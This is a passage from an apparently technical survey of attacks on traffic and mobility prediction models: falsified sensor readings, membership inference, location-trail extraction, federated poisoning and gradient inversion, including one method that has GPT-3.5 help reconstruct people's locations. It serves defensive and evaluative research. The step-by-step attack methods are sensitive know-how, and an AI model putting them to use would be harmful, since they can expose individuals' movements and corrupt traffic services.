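The Californian freeway case from the start of the report shows that a small change to the readings can cause a larger error in the forecast. The attacker lowered the readings by about 10 mph, to 58.6 mph, and Zhang's undefended Graph WaveNet model forecast 31 mph, 37 mph below the true speed.

A service that relied only on the false current speed would overestimate the travel time by 16%, whereas one that used the forecast would overestimate it by 120%. Most of the error therefore comes from the model. It has learned that a smooth drop in speed across neighbouring sensors often precedes a jam, so the attacker only has to imitate the beginning of a jam.

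The 26% increase that Zhang considers enough to trigger rerouting comes from a milder forecast of 53.9 mph, made by a model trained to resist this attack. Although the altered readings misled the forecaster, a detector trained for the same study to find them could distinguish them from real congestion. This weakens Zhang's argument that a forecaster cannot ignore such readings without also ignoring real congestion.

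### What the simulations leave out

Zhang and the earlier teams altered archived readings and gave them directly to a model; they did not attack a live traffic service. In PeMS, false data would first have to get through 30-second sampling, fault tests and gap-filling. A navigation service would also receive speeds from phones on the same road, which could contradict the false readings. These steps might stop some of the attacks, but the experiments did not measure how many.

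Zhang's results should be treated with particular caution because they come from a single-author July 2026 preprint and the largest ones assume white-box access. The 2021 and 2022 studies support the basic finding that small sets of false readings can mislead these models, but they did not test false slowdowns on a single road.

The experiments also measure only the attack's effect on the forecast. Whether a predicted jam would divert drivers depends on the other routes available and how the service compares them. If drivers left the road, true speeds would change there and on the alternative routes, which would change the genuine readings used for the next forecast. A fixed archive doesn't include these changes, so the attack could be weaker or stronger on a real road.

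## Recovering training records from a deployed model

A privacy attack uses a model's outputs to learn about the people whose movements the model was trained on. Unlike poisoning and evasion, which make forecasts wrong, it changes neither the data nor the forecasts.

### What a model can reveal

A traffic prediction model trained on vehicle counts learns from records such as 140 vehicles passing one loop detector between 8:00 and 8:05. An attacker who recovered that record exactly would still not know who was driving. Speeds averaged over many phones also protect drivers' identities, but less so on a nearly empty road, where the average may describe a single car.

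Next-location models carry the greatest risk. Removing names from their training data helps little if a location trail starts and ends at the person's home, because the address can identify them.

Demand models fall in between. They learn how many trips begin or end in each area in each hour, and a count of one in a quiet area at 3 a.m. describes one passenger. Published counts of small groups have the same weakness. Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023), in *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, warn that even aggregated traces can reveal individual movements, so they add noise to tables of trips between regions. Separately, parties that train a model jointly can leak records through the updates they exchange.

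### Reconstruction, membership and routine

Suppose an attacker uses a model to infer, correctly, that Anna was at a clinic on Tuesday morning. The attacker may have reconstructed the visit from traces that her record left in the model. But if Anna works at the clinic, anyone who knew her routine could have guessed this without the model. In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker usually has much of Anna's record already and wants to know whether it was in the training data.

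Comparing the attack's accuracy with two baselines helps to tell these cases apart. The first is a guess made from routine, without the model. The second, the non-member baseline, is the same attack run on records that were not in the training data. If the attack is right 78% of the time, the guess from routine 70%, and the attack on non-members 76%, then using the model adds eight percentage points, but only two of them come from training on the record.

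Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, count as leakage only what a model reveals about people in its training data (members) beyond what it reveals about everyone else. They argue for this comparison because any useful model captures patterns that hold for a whole population, and so allows inferences even about people whose data nobody collected.

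This standard makes sense for a model trained on thousands of people, but it is too lenient for a model personalised to one user, because the general patterns that model learns are the user's habits. Somebody who extracts Anna's weekly routine from her model has learned something private, even if the model has not memorised any individual visit.

### Inverting a next-location model

Suppose a student's model takes the last two locations and gives a probability for each possible next one. The attacker knows that the student was in a dormitory, then somewhere unknown, then in the library. To fill the gap, the attacker enters each candidate location into the model and notes its confidence in the library. The attacker then weights this by the prior, which is how often the student visits the candidate anyway:

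score = confidence in the known next location × prior probability of the candidate

With three candidates, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Confidence in the library | Prior | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 24% |
| Gym | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Clinic | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 16% |

The attacker would guess the gym. The prior alone would have pointed to the café, so here the model changed the answer.

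The method works worst on rare visits, which are often the most sensitive. Even if the model assigned a probability of 1 to the student going from the clinic to the library, the clinic would score only 0.10, less than the gym.

### Personalised models on a university campus

Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021), in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, tested this attack on WiFi logs from a university campus, covering 300 students and about 150 buildings in the autumn of 2019. They trained a general model on 200 of the students, then adapted it separately to each of the other 100. Each personalised model predicted the student's next building from the building, arrival time, length of stay and day of the week of two earlier visits.

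The attacker in this study is the company that runs the service. It never receives a student's location history, but it can query the student's model and see the confidence for every building.

A missing visit has an unknown building, arrival time and duration, so there are many combinations to try. Trying them all for 100 students took 82 hours, while a faster version took 41 minutes. The faster version assumed that each visit begins as soon as the previous one ends, so if the next visit began at 14:00 and the missing visit lasted 50 minutes, the missing visit must have begun at 13:10. It also skipped buildings that never reached 1% confidence in a few trial queries.

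The faster attack placed the correct building among its top three guesses in 77.61% of cases, compared with 79.64% for the exhaustive search. A third version, which used gradients to adjust the unknown inputs, stayed below 16%. Atrey and colleagues suggest that gradients work poorly here because buildings are separate categories with no values in between.

The main attacker knew the next location and all the details of one of the two earlier visits. An attacker who knew only the next location did about as well. Both also knew exactly how often the student visited each building, which is a lot to assume. Replacing those frequencies with estimates reduced the attack's success by 5% to 10%. One estimate gave 75% to the student's most likely building and divided the rest equally among the others.

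The attack therefore needs little background knowledge, which may also mean that much of its success comes from people's routines. Three guesses might be enough to cover a student's dormitory, dining hall and main lecture building. When Atrey and colleagues tested the model without the prior, the attack became less effective. They do not report a test of the prior without the model, or a comparison between visits inside and outside the training data. Their result shows that a provider could infer many past locations, but not how many it could have guessed without the model.

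The attack worked best on students whose movements were predictable. Across users, its success had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy of the personalised model. When the researchers repeated the test with 2,956 WiFi access points instead of buildings, the attack was less successful and the correlation fell to 0.08.

### Exposure as a measure of memorisation

A model has memorised a record if it gives that record a much higher probability than comparable records it was not trained on. Researchers who study language models measure this with a score called exposure:

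exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

|R| is the number of candidate records, and rank is the true record's position when the candidates are sorted from most to least likely. A true record that comes first among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of 10 bits. If it comes 512th, the exposure is 1 bit, so the model has barely narrowed the search.

A record that ranks first among 16 candidates scores only 4 bits, the maximum for a list of that length. Raw scores therefore cannot be compared between people whose candidate lists differ in length.

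The candidates also need to be realistic. For a language model, researchers can plant a made-up identity number in the training text and compare it with other random numbers. Random locations don't work in the same way, because a trail that jumps across the city every half hour is so unrealistic that a model would rank any real trail above it, even if it had memorised nothing.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, instead compare each training trail with reference trajectories, which are plausible trails that the model was not trained on. They build these references in three ways:

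- To test for memorised locations, they use other people's trails with a similar sequence of movements, usually in different places.
- To test for a memorised link between home and work, they use trails with a similar home or workplace and a similar commuting distance.
- To test for memorised segments, they take the person's own trail and change a four-hour stretch. They reorder the locations, substitute a stretch from another day, or keep the person in one place.

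The paper reports two scores besides exposure. Preference is the rank divided by |R|, so values near 0 suggest memorisation. Magnitude is the difference between the model's log-likelihood for the real trail and its average log-likelihood for the references.

Kouam and colleagues introduce preference to make people comparable, but it only partly does so. Exposure equals −log₂(preference), so the two scores contain the same information on different scales. First place still gives a preference of 0.0625 among 16 trails and 0.001 among 1,024. Preference is practical because a threshold such as "in the top 10%" can be applied to everyone in the same way, which matters here because the reference sets ranged from 100 to 144,891 trails.

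### An audit of three mobility datasets

The audit used phone-network records from Shanghai and Shenzhen and GPS traces from a Japanese urban area. Kouam and colleagues cut the data into three-day trails with one location every half hour, and trained each model on 2,000 of them. These are the results of the location test for a basic recurrent neural network:

| Dataset | People | Places | Median exposure, bits | Training trails ranked in the top 10% |
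|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Telecom | 6,132 | 2,939 | 1.79 | 21.8% |
| Shenzhen Urban | 78,591 | 965 | 4.19 | 67% |
| YJMob100K (Japan) | 99,610 | 30,785 | 5.64 | 88.9% |

If a training trail were no different from its references, it would have about a 10% chance of ranking in the top 10%. Training trails ranked there more often than that in all three datasets, about twice as often in the Shanghai data and almost nine times as often in the Japanese data. In their introduction, Kouam and colleagues report strong memorisation signals for up to 85% of trajectories in some settings, slightly less than the highest figure in their detailed results.

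The audit compares members with non-members, since the references are trails that were not in the training data. But the references come from different places, which alone could explain part of the gap. Suppose Ben's trail passes through the central station, while his references follow similar movements in the suburbs. The model may rank Ben's trail first only because many other training trails pass through the station. Training a second model without Ben's trail would test this. If his trail still ranked first, his own record would not be the cause. Kouam and colleagues do not describe such a control.

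The small training sets add to this doubt. Two thousand trails can't cover 30,785 places well, so a model may give a reference trail a low probability because its locations were rare or absent in training. This might help explain why the signal was strongest in the Japanese data, where the network predicted the next location correctly only 18% of the time. A commercial model trained on millions of trails might behave differently.

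The segment test avoids much of this problem because most of its references stay within the person's own set of places. It found far less memorisation in Shenzhen, with preferences mostly between 0.6 and 1. The model usually gave the altered versions a higher probability than the real trail. This result may understate memorisation, since some altered versions keep the person in one place for four hours, which is very common behaviour. Still, the contrast suggests that the network learned where people go more than the exact order of their movements.

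The people with the strongest signals moved around least and returned most often to the same places, so predictable people were at higher risk in this audit, as in the campus study. However, Kouam and colleagues filled many gaps in the data by assuming that people were at home at night and at work during the day. This made the trails more regular than the original records and may have affected the link between predictability and risk.

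More accurate models did not always memorise more. In Shenzhen, the most accurate model predicted 92.7% of next locations and had an average exposure of 2.49 bits. The least accurate, a very small graph-based network, predicted only 32% but had the highest average exposure, at 5.07 bits. An operator may therefore be able to choose a model that predicts well and memorises less.

### From memorisation to extraction

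The exposure score is calculated from the true trail, which an attacker doesn't have, so a high score does not mean that an attacker can recover the trail. Kouam and colleagues therefore simulated two attacks in which part of the trail is missing.

In one attack, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a person's trail and uses the model to extend it to 72 hours. At each half-hour step, the search keeps the five most probable versions. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the true continuation's rank, so a score of 1 means it ranked tenth and a score of 3 means it ranked thousandth. In the other attack, the attacker knows the person's home and tries to find their workplace. The attacker assumes the person stays at home until 6 a.m., extends the trail through the morning commute and checks how highly the model ranks the true workplace during working hours.

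In both attacks on the Shanghai data, trails with a higher memorisation magnitude tended to take fewer attempts to recover. The link was weaker elsewhere. For workplaces, the results for strongly and weakly memorised trails were sometimes almost the same.

This link gives only limited support to the paper's conclusion that memorised patterns are easy to extract, because routine behaviour could also produce it. If someone spends three days at home, the model is likely to give that trail a high probability, and an attacker can complete it by assuming that nothing changes. Showing that memorisation itself helps the attacker would require comparing equally predictable people inside and outside the training data.

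### Membership inference with shadow models

Models often give more confident answers on records they were trained on. An attacker can use this to test for membership, but first has to learn how large the difference normally is. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target model that the attacker trains. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker collects or invents records that resemble the target's training data.
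2. The attacker trains many shadow models on different samples of these records, and keeps a list of which records each model used.
3. The attacker queries every shadow model with records it was trained on and records it was not, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two groups of answers apart.
5. The attacker queries the real model with the target person's record and passes the answer to the classifier.

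The attacker may not need real data for the first step. Shokri and colleagues also generated records, either from general statistics about the population or by changing random records until the target model classified them with high confidence.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" (Shokri et al., 2017) tested whether an attacker could tell which records a model had been trained on. One test used location check-ins from Bangkok. Each record listed which of 318 areas and 128 types of venue a person had visited, and a model built with Google's machine-learning service sorted people into 30 groups with similar habits. The attack found almost all of the training records, and between 60% and 80% of the records it identified as training records were correct. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the tested records were not in the training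 data.

The attacker in this test already had the person's full record, so the attack could reveal only whether the model had been trained on it. The model was also heavily overfitted, which makes training records easier to recognise. It classified all of them correctly but only 66% of new records. The model sorted people into types rather than predicting their next location, so the figures are only a rough guide to next-location models.

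Precision also depends on the equal split between members and non-members. At a precision of 70%, an attack that finds all 100 members in a balanced test also wrongly flags about 43 of the 100 non-members. If only 100 people in a population of 10,000 were members, the same error rate would produce about 4,240 false alarms, and only about 2% of those flagged would be members. An attacker with other reasons to suspect a particular person would do better.

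### Finding one person in published counts

Membership inference can also work without a model to query. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) applies it to tables of how many members of a group were at each location in each hour. Suppose a woman enters a quiet station at 5 a.m. every weekday. If a group of ten didn't include her, its count for that station and hour would probably be zero, whereas a group of 1,000 may well include somebody else who was there.

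The researchers set up the attack as a game. The attacker names a target, and a second player publishes the counts for a random group that either includes the target or has another person in their place. The attacker then has to guess whether the group includes the target. To prepare, the attacker trains a classifier on groups whose membership is known, using statistics such as the mean, maximum and variance of the counts at each location.

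The main data covered the 10,000 most heavily used London travel cards in March 2010. The table gives the attack's average AUC, the ranking score used earlier for anomaly detectors. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the attacker already knew | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movements of 1,100 travellers that week, including the target | 0.83 | Closer to 0.5 | Not tested |
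| Earlier counts for the same groups, and whether the target was in each | Over 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier counts for other groups, and whether the target was in each | 0.78 | About 0.5 | Slightly above 0.5 |

Half of the groups did not contain the target, so the tests included a non-member baseline. The scores of 0.99 came from tests in which the attacker had already seen earlier counts for the same groups and knew which of them included the target. The classifier may only have had to recognise a familiar group, without detecting the target's contribution. This would still be a risk if an agency published weekly counts for a fixed group, but it is much less serious than finding an unknown person among 9,500.

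Irregular movement gave some protection. In a second dataset, which covered 534 San Francisco taxis, an attacker who knew the movements of 106 taxis reached an AUC of only 0.68 for groups of 100.

Groups of 1,000 may be less safe than the first row of the table suggests. A later paper, *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Guépin and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack that needs no information about other people's movements. The attack estimates some general statistics from the published counts, generates artificial travellers to match, and combines them into practice groups with and without the target.

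On groups of 1,000 people, this attack reached an AUC of 0.99 on both of its datasets, one of phone records and one of Twitter posts from Milan, so group size alone is evidently not a reliable safeguard. On the phone records it still reached 0.84 when the attacker knew only a random 10% of the target's visits, even though the counts included noise meant to hide any single visit. Guan and colleagues also improved the training by using pairs of practice groups that differ only in whether they include the target. Because both the data and the methods differ from those of the London study, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference in results.

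These attacks use the counts themselves. One person's contribution should be harder to isolate from the predictions of a model trained on those counts, because the predictions combine many hours and places, but neither study measured how much harder.

### A taxi-demand model

Ozeki, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserved Taxi Demand Prediction System Utilizing Distributed Data*, attacked a prediction model. They used records of about 17,000 trips from five taxi operators in Japan to count hourly pick-ups and drop-offs in cells roughly a kilometre wide. Their model classified future demand in a cell as low, medium or high.

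The attacker enters a place, a time and the recent demand there, and looks at the probabilities the model returns. If one class has an unusually high probability, the attacker concludes that the example was in the training data.

A successful attack shows that the operator trained on the demand in a certain cell at a certain hour. Ozeki and colleagues describe the danger as exposing whether a particular person's taxi ride was used in training, but the attacker's query does not contain a ride. To link the demand to a person, the attacker would also need to know that the cell had very few trips in that hour and who might have taken one. This is conceivable in a village at night but unlikely near a busy railway station.

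A model can also make high-confidence predictions for records it was not trained on. It will predict low demand in an industrial area at 4 a.m. with high confidence, whether or not that particular night was in its training data, because demand there is usually low at that hour. An attacker who relies on confidence alone could wrongly conclude that the model was trained on that night's data.

Ozeki and colleagues mainly aimed to test a defence that trains models jointly across similar operators without pooling their trips, and that uses a training method intended to reduce overfitting. They report a 40.4% improvement in resistance to the attack over a model trained on the raw data. This figure compares two models, so it does not show how far above chance the attack performed on either. An operator would need that number, and results for sparsely used cells, to judge the risk to its passengers.

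## Attacks on models trained jointly by many parties

Federated learning lets cities, taxi firms and phone owners train a forecasting model together by exchanging model updates, which keeps their raw data off the central server. But a participant can send a false update, and anyone who reads a genuine update may be able to work out the data behind it.

### One round of training

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, divide a round of federated learning into three steps:

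1. The server sends the current global model to all the participants, known as clients, or to a selection of them.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back an update, which lists the change in every parameter.
3. The server combines the updates and adds the result to the global model.

The aggregation rule is the method the server uses to combine updates, usually a simple average. The rounds continue until the model meets a stopping condition.

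The server has no access to the readings, so it cannot check whether an update was calculated from real readings, altered readings or none at all. Keeping the readings local does not make them private either, because each client calculates its update from them and the update therefore contains information about them.

### Averages, medians and trust scores

Suppose five districts jointly train a model to forecast traffic speed. For one parameter, the four honest districts send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the attacker sends 100. The mean is 20.8, so a single district has controlled the result. The attacker could also reverse the direction of training by sending −9, which would make the mean −1.

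Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of any one client:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. Here it is 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives 1.03.
- Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. It adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number assumed to be malicious. With n = 5 and f = 1, an update of 1.0 scores 0.1, while the update of 100 scores 197.9. Krum therefore keeps 1.0.
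- Trust scores need a small clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. The update of 100 points the same way as the honest ones, so the server also has to limit the size of updates.

Fang and colleagues object that a server rarely has clean data that represents its clients, and that collecting such data could defeat the purpose of federated learning. A road agency with its own detectors may be more able than most to supply such data, but its freeway readings would be a poor standard for judging a client that covers city streets.

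### How differences between districts help an attacker

The honest updates in this example nearly agree, and the median stays at 1.0 whatever the attacker sends. Real districts often disagree, because a commuter suburb and a ski resort have different traffic. Suppose the honest updates are −0.5, 0.2, 1.0 and 2.5. If the attacker sends −0.6, the median of all five is 0.2, and if the attacker sends 2.6, it is 1.0. The attacker can move the result anywhere between 0.2 and 1.0 while looking much like an honest district.

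A stricter outlier test could make matters worse. With the attacker at −0.6, the update furthest from the average is the honest 2.5.

Fang and colleagues try to solve this by making the set of updates more uniform. In their method, FoundationFL, the server finds the update furthest from the extremes, adds copies of it and then applies the median or trimmed mean. If the attacker sends −0.6, the server would copy the update of 1.0, and adding two copies would raise the median from 0.2 to 1.0.

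However, the attacker can influence which update the server copies. If the attacker sends 5, the update furthest from the extremes becomes 2.5, and two copies of it move the median from 1.0 to 2.5. This example has only one parameter, which makes it a harsh test for a method that compares whole updates, but Fang and colleagues report that FoundationFL clearly outperformed existing robust methods in experiments with six datasets and 12 attacks.

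### Forecasts of data volume, not vehicles

The best-studied related case is mobile-network traffic prediction, where "traffic" means the calls, messages and data that pass through a base station. As with road traffic, many sites each hold their own history, and their traffic follows daily cycles.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li (2022) used records from Milan and the Italian province of Trentino. They treated 100 map cells in each area as clients and made 20 of them malicious. Each malicious client had access to only the global model and its own data, and did not coordinate with other attackers.

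The malicious client first reverses the previous global update. It then briefly trains the model to make larger errors on the client's own data, and multiplies the resulting update by about 1,000. Without a defence, the attack raised the mean squared error by a factor of more than 10⁸, and the detailed results imply factors between 3 × 10⁸ and 6 × 10¹¹.

On Milan's internet data, with plain averaging, the mean absolute error rose by a factor of about 26,000, from 0.23 to 5,941. The mean squared error rose by a factor of about 320 million, but squaring the errors exaggerates the damage. By either measure the forecasts were useless, and an operator would notice immediately.

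Zheng and Li also tested false training data on a centrally trained model. Letting malicious stations change their readings by up to 20% of the range in their own data raised the mean squared error by 28% to 240%. False readings affect a model only through training, so a limit on the readings restricts the damage, whereas a false update changes the parameters directly.

Robust aggregation alone did not stop the attack on federated training, partly because the server used only ten clients in each round, of which two on average were malicious. The chance of drawing five or more malicious clients was about 2.5% in a single round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds was over 90%. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum, averaged six of the ten updates, so in such a round it had to include at least one malicious update, and one update of that size can ruin the model.

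Checking the size of updates helped much more. The server looked for updates over 40 times the median length or far outside the usual spread, which forced attackers to send smaller ones. Zheng and Li say the attack still raised the error by about 20% when the server combined this check with robust aggregation. With Multi-Krum, the increase ranged from 5% for calls in Milan to 91% for text messages in Trentino. The size check alone kept the increase for the Trentino messages to 41%. They suggest that robust aggregation can discard useful information along with the poison.

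### Fake base stations

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can take over genuine base stations. Their attacker adds fake ones, much as the Waze researchers added simulated vehicles. (This Zhang is not the author of the 2026 evasion study.)

The fake stations know only the initial and current global models. They pull each parameter towards its value in a base model by sending

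η × base value + (1 − η) × current value

If the base value is 0, the current value is 1 and η is 10, a fake station sends −9. It overshoots the base value so that the combined value still moves towards the base when the server combines its message with honest ones. The attack then adjusts η in steps.

The table gives the MAE on Milan's internet data with 20% malicious or fake stations. Zhang and colleagues capped errors at 100. GLID is their proposed defence:

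| Aggregation rule | No attack | Zheng and Li's attack | Fake stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.211 | 0.698 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.217 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 | 100 |
| FLTrust (trust scores) | 0.242 | 3.182 | 100 |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.212 | 72.4 |

GLID performed best against the fake stations, but its error of 72.4 was still more than 300 times the normal level. With median aggregation, the MAE was 0.258 when 10% of stations were fake and reached the cap at 20%. This jump is surprising because, with 20% fakes, the median of each parameter still lies within the range of the honest values. Small shifts may have built up from round to round.

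The sizes of these errors are doubtful because a mean squared error can never be smaller than the square of the MAE for the same forecasts. For GLID under the fake-station attack, the square of the MAE is about 5,200, but Zhang and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.5. Several other results have the same problem. Their version of Zheng and Li's attack also roughly tripled the MAE under plain averaging, whereas the original multiplied it by thousands.

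GLID's design may explain part of its weakness. For each parameter, its default version rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean and gives the remaining values more weight the closer they are to the mean. But extreme values also increase the standard deviation. In the five-district example, the mean is 20.8 and the standard deviation is 39.6, so GLID keeps the update of 100, which is only two standard deviations from the mean. The weighting then lowers the result from 20.8 to 6.8, which is still far from 1.0. If a fifth of the clients send the same extreme value and the rest roughly agree, that value is about two standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that GLID kept the error close to normal against five other attacks.

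### Counting directions instead of sizes

Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025), in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*, limit each client's influence through a term in the server's calculation that depends only on whether the client's parameter is above or below the global value. If both are above it, a parameter of 100 has no more effect through this term than one of 1.1. The clients also add privacy noise to their data, and the server updates the model without waiting for slow clients.

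On Milan data, the MAE of one-hour forecasts was 28.08 without attackers, 27.98 with 10% malicious clients and 29.83 with 30%. For forecasts a day ahead, the MAE rose from 43.58 without attackers to 48.80 with 30% malicious clients. These errors are on a different scale from those in the table above.

With 10% malicious clients, the method did slightly better than two related methods, whose one-hour errors were 29.79 and 30.66. The robustness comparison covers only those two, so it is unclear how well the method would defend against fake stations compared with GLID or a median.

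### Vehicles as clients

Road-traffic forecasters could have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues cite several federated ones that use graph neural networks and combine updates by averaging, and a single client can control the average.

In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) studied poisoning of a model that classifies road surfaces from vehicle camera images, not one that forecasts traffic. Malicious vehicles relabelled their own training images, for example from "uneven" to "smooth". Existing defences did not keep the model's performance close to its normal level. Liu and Papadimitratos give three reasons, one of which is that those defences do not repair a global model that is already corrupted. Excluding an attacker prevents further poisoning, but the earlier damage remains in the model's parameters.

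Robust aggregation also depends on attackers making up less than half of the clients, or less than some lower threshold. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states that its aggregation method offers no guarantee beyond that threshold, and recommends separately monitoring accuracy across the fleet. The threshold could be easy to exceed if joining takes little money or effort. In the Waze tests, one server ran 1,000 simulated vehicles, so a federated service open to any phone would need a way to verify that its clients are real.

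### Working back from a gradient

Gradient inversion reconstructs training data from the gradient that a client shares. In a very small model, this takes only a division. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next speed as w × current speed + b, with w = 1 and b = 0. A client trains it on one example, in which the speed falls from 50 to 40 mph. The model predicts 50, 10 mph too high. For squared error, the gradient is 2 × 10 × 50 = 1,000 for w and 2 × 10 = 20 for b. Dividing 1,000 by 20 recovers the current speed of 50 mph.

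The server divides 1,000 by 20 to get 50, the client's exact reading. It then halves 20 to get the error, 10, and subtracts that from the prediction to get the next speed, 40 mph.

Averaging over several examples makes this harder. If the client also trains on a fall from 60 to 55 mph, the average gradient is 800 for w and 15 for b. The division now gives 53.3, which matches neither reading. For a neural network, the attacker has to search instead:

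1. Choose a dummy location and a dummy next location.
2. Calculate the gradient they would produce in the global model.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the client's.
4. Adjust the dummy data to reduce the difference, and repeat.

When the two gradients nearly match, the dummy location is probably close to the real one. The usual attacker is an "honest but curious" server, which follows the training procedure but also studies what it receives.

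Evidence from other fields is mixed on how practical this is. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Later attacks have overcome some of these limits. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes research on recovering large batches of examples and on leakage that accumulates over many rounds.

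### Recovering locations with ST-GIA

A different team from Zheng and Li adapted the search to next-location models. The attack, ST-GIA, comes from Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. It uses three facts about movement data:

- People move continuously, so after the first round the search starts from the location recovered in the previous round. This raised the success rate by at least 20% compared with random starting points.
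- Travellers are usually on roads, so the attack moves any guess that falls elsewhere to the nearest point on the road network.
- A client trains on the same location in several rounds, so the attacker can average several reconstructions of it.

The researchers tested ST-GIA on 100 users from each of three datasets, including New York bus records and Gowalla, a collection of location check-ins. They counted a reconstruction within 500 metres of the true location as a success. In the first round, ST-GIA recovered 89.5% of the New York locations, compared with 78.1% for the best general-purpose attack. By round 50, its success rate had fallen to 42.5%. On Gowalla, it fell from 56.2% to 18.7%.

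The decline fits the small speed example. As the model improves, its errors shrink and so does the gradient. If a prediction is exactly right, both gradient values are zero and the division reveals nothing to the server. Clients are therefore most exposed early in training, and restarting from an untrained model could expose them again.

The first-round search starts from random noise, so it cannot have succeeded by using knowledge of a person's routine, as the campus attack described earlier could have. The danger to individuals may still be lower than the New York results suggest, because buses follow fixed routes along roads. A location estimate that is off by 500 metres can reveal a neighbourhood, but usually not an address.

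ST-GIA reconstructs locations, not road-sensor readings, and Zheng and colleagues leave traffic-flow prediction for future work. *TS-Inverse* (2025) presents a gradient inversion attack for federated time-series forecasting, which includes traffic forecasting.

### Adding a language model

In *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tried to improve the attack in later rounds. The new version, ST-GIA+, gives the locations recovered so far to GPT-3.5, which suggests five places where the person might be next. The attacker then picks the suggestion closest to the result of the gradient search. ST-GIA+ also discards outlying reconstructions before averaging the most similar ones.

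The table combines the success rates from the first paper with the average errors from the second, which are apparently in metres:

| Dataset and round | ST-GIA: within 500 m | ST-GIA: average error | ST-GIA+: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, round 1 | 89.5% | 17 | 17 |
| New York, round 50 | 42.5% | 1,563 | 959 |
| Gowalla, round 1 | 56.2% | 22 | 22 |
| Gowalla, round 50 | 18.7% | 1,693 | 1,247 |

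The language model made no difference in the first round, when it had no earlier results to work from. By round 50, ST-GIA+ had reduced the average error by 39% in New York and 26% on Gowalla, but the error was still about a kilometre.

The success rates and average errors can't come from the same set of reconstructions. If 43.8% of the first-round Gowalla locations were at least 500 metres off, the average error would be at least 219 metres, not 22. The later paper may have used a different setup or left out failed attacks, so its first-round errors are weak evidence that an attacker can usually pinpoint a person.

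Much of the improvement from ST-GIA+ probably comes from predictable movement rather than extra information in the gradient. Conventional location predictors also helped, and one trained on the New York data helped more than the same design trained on phone-app data. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5, perhaps because the researchers used a prompt written for the older model. Two attention-based forecasters leaked less than simpler ones after the same number of rounds. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to faster training.

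### Hiding updates or inspecting them

The defences against poisoning and gradient inversion conflict, because the server has to compare individual updates to detect poisoning, but clients have to hide those updates from the server to prevent gradient inversion.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide each party's update from the server and reveal only the sum. In the five-district example, the server would receive a total of 104. It could not determine whether all five districts had sent 20.8 or one had sent 100, nor could it calculate a median, a Krum score or the size of any one update.

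A compromise would be to reveal the sums for small groups and take the median of the group averages. But one malicious client can corrupt its whole group. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server forms groups at random, the calculated share of groups with only honest clients is about 64% for pairs, 51% for groups of three and 11% for groups of ten. The median therefore needs groups of two or three, which hide each member's update poorly.

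Clients can instead add noise to their data or updates, which weakens gradient inversion but reduces accuracy. The noise also makes honest clients' updates differ more from one another, so an attacker's updates are harder to detect.

Whether participants should hide their model updates depends on whom they distrust. City departments that already share detector readings with a road agency lose little if the agency inspects their updates. Competing taxi firms, or phone owners whose updates could reveal where they live, have more reason to hide theirs, even though this weakens protection against poisoning.

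## Checking readings against independent sources

A road agency or navigation service that collects readings directly can compare them with another source that covers the same road, which a server in federated learning cannot do. An attacker who falsifies only one of the two sources creates a disagreement that the operator can measure.

### A test of disagreement

Suppose a loop detector reports 62 mph with a standard error of 3 mph, meaning that its random errors are typically about that size. Phones on the same stretch report 35 mph with a standard error of 4 mph. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two speeds has a standard error of √(3² + 4²) = 5 mph. The speeds differ by 27 mph, or 5.4 standard errors. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million comparisons.

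The result is the same whether an attacker simulated slow phones or tampered with the detector to hide a real jam. Averaging the two sources doesn't show which is false either. The usual weighted average, which favours the more precise source, is 52 mph, a speed consistent with neither source.

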